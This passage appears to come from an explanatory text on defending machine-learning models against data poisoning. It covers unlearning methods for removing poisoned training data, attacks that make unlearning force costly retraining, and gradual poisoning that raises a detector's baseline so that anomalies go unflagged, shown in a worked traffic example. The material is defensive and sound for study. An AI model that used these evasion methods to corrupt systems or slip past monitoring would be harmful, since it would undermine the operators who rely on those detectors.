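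Pawelczyk and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2024 paper, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), they also highlighted the difficulties that arise when the defender does not know all the manipulated data. Unlike a person withdrawing their own photos, a poisoner does not tell the defender which data to remove.

Even a defender who has a complete list of the poisoned images may fail to repair the model. *MUBox* (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels, then tested several unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving them the full list of poisoned images. The results varied with the method and the attack. One method could no longer preserve the model's test accuracy when the number of images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, while another balanced forgetting and accuracy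 fairly well.

In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) address the harder case in which the defender has found only some of the poison. They point out that retraining fails here too, because the remaining poison gives the new model the same fault. Unlearning with their method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. But they designed it to remove backdoors, where the defender wants to erase one unusual association and keep everything else. After an availability attack, the errors may be spread over the whole task, and the defender wants to raise accuracy.

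An attacker can also make unlearning require much more computation. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues on systems that unlearn approximately and retrain from scratch when the approximation becomes too inaccurate. The attacker designs the poison so that deleting it causes a large approximation error. Each deletion then triggers the full retraining the system was meant to avoid.

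With any of these methods, the defender can judge the repair by testing the model on trusted data again. If they used the trusted set to locate the poison and choose a method, they need fresh trusted examples for this test.

### Poison that arrives slowly

All these methods depend on someone noticing a drop, and an attacker can delay this by adding poison gradually. Systems that keep relearning what is normal are especially vulnerable. Suppose a detector flags network traffic that is more than 10% above the normal level, and recalculates that level each week from the traffic it accepted. The level starts at 100, so a burst of 160 raises an alarm. An attacker who adds traffic to raise the normal level by 5% a week never sets off the detector. After eight weeks, the normal level is 148, the alarm threshold is 162 and a burst of 160 goes undetected.

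Comparing each week's level with the original would reveal the attack in the second week, when the level passes 110. But legitimate growth in traffic would also trigger the alarm, so someone has to check where the extra traffic comes from.

In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues studied gradual poisoning of such detectors in the networks that carry traffic between cities. The detectors learned the main patterns of variation in normal traffic and flagged whatever did not fit. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the proposed defence replaced variance, the usual measure of variation, with a measure based on the median. Variance squares each deviation from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it, while a median hardly changes unless a large share of the values do. The median-based measure makes each step of the attack less effective, but it does not provide a fixed point of comparison.

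A defender who regularly retrains a spam filter can compare each new version with the same old, well-tested one. If the attack lowers accuracy by half a percentage point a week and the defender has enough trusted messages to detect a one-point difference, this comparison would probably reveal the attack after two or three weeks.

If the defender notices the drop only after ten weeks, leaving out one week's data at a time will not help much, because each week accounts for only about half a point of accuracy. They can instead start with the training data from before the decline, add the later weeks one by one, and compare each retrained model with the old one. They should set aside any week that lowers accuracy. They should also check the total loss over several weeks, because the attack first went unnoticed as a series of losses too small to detect individually.
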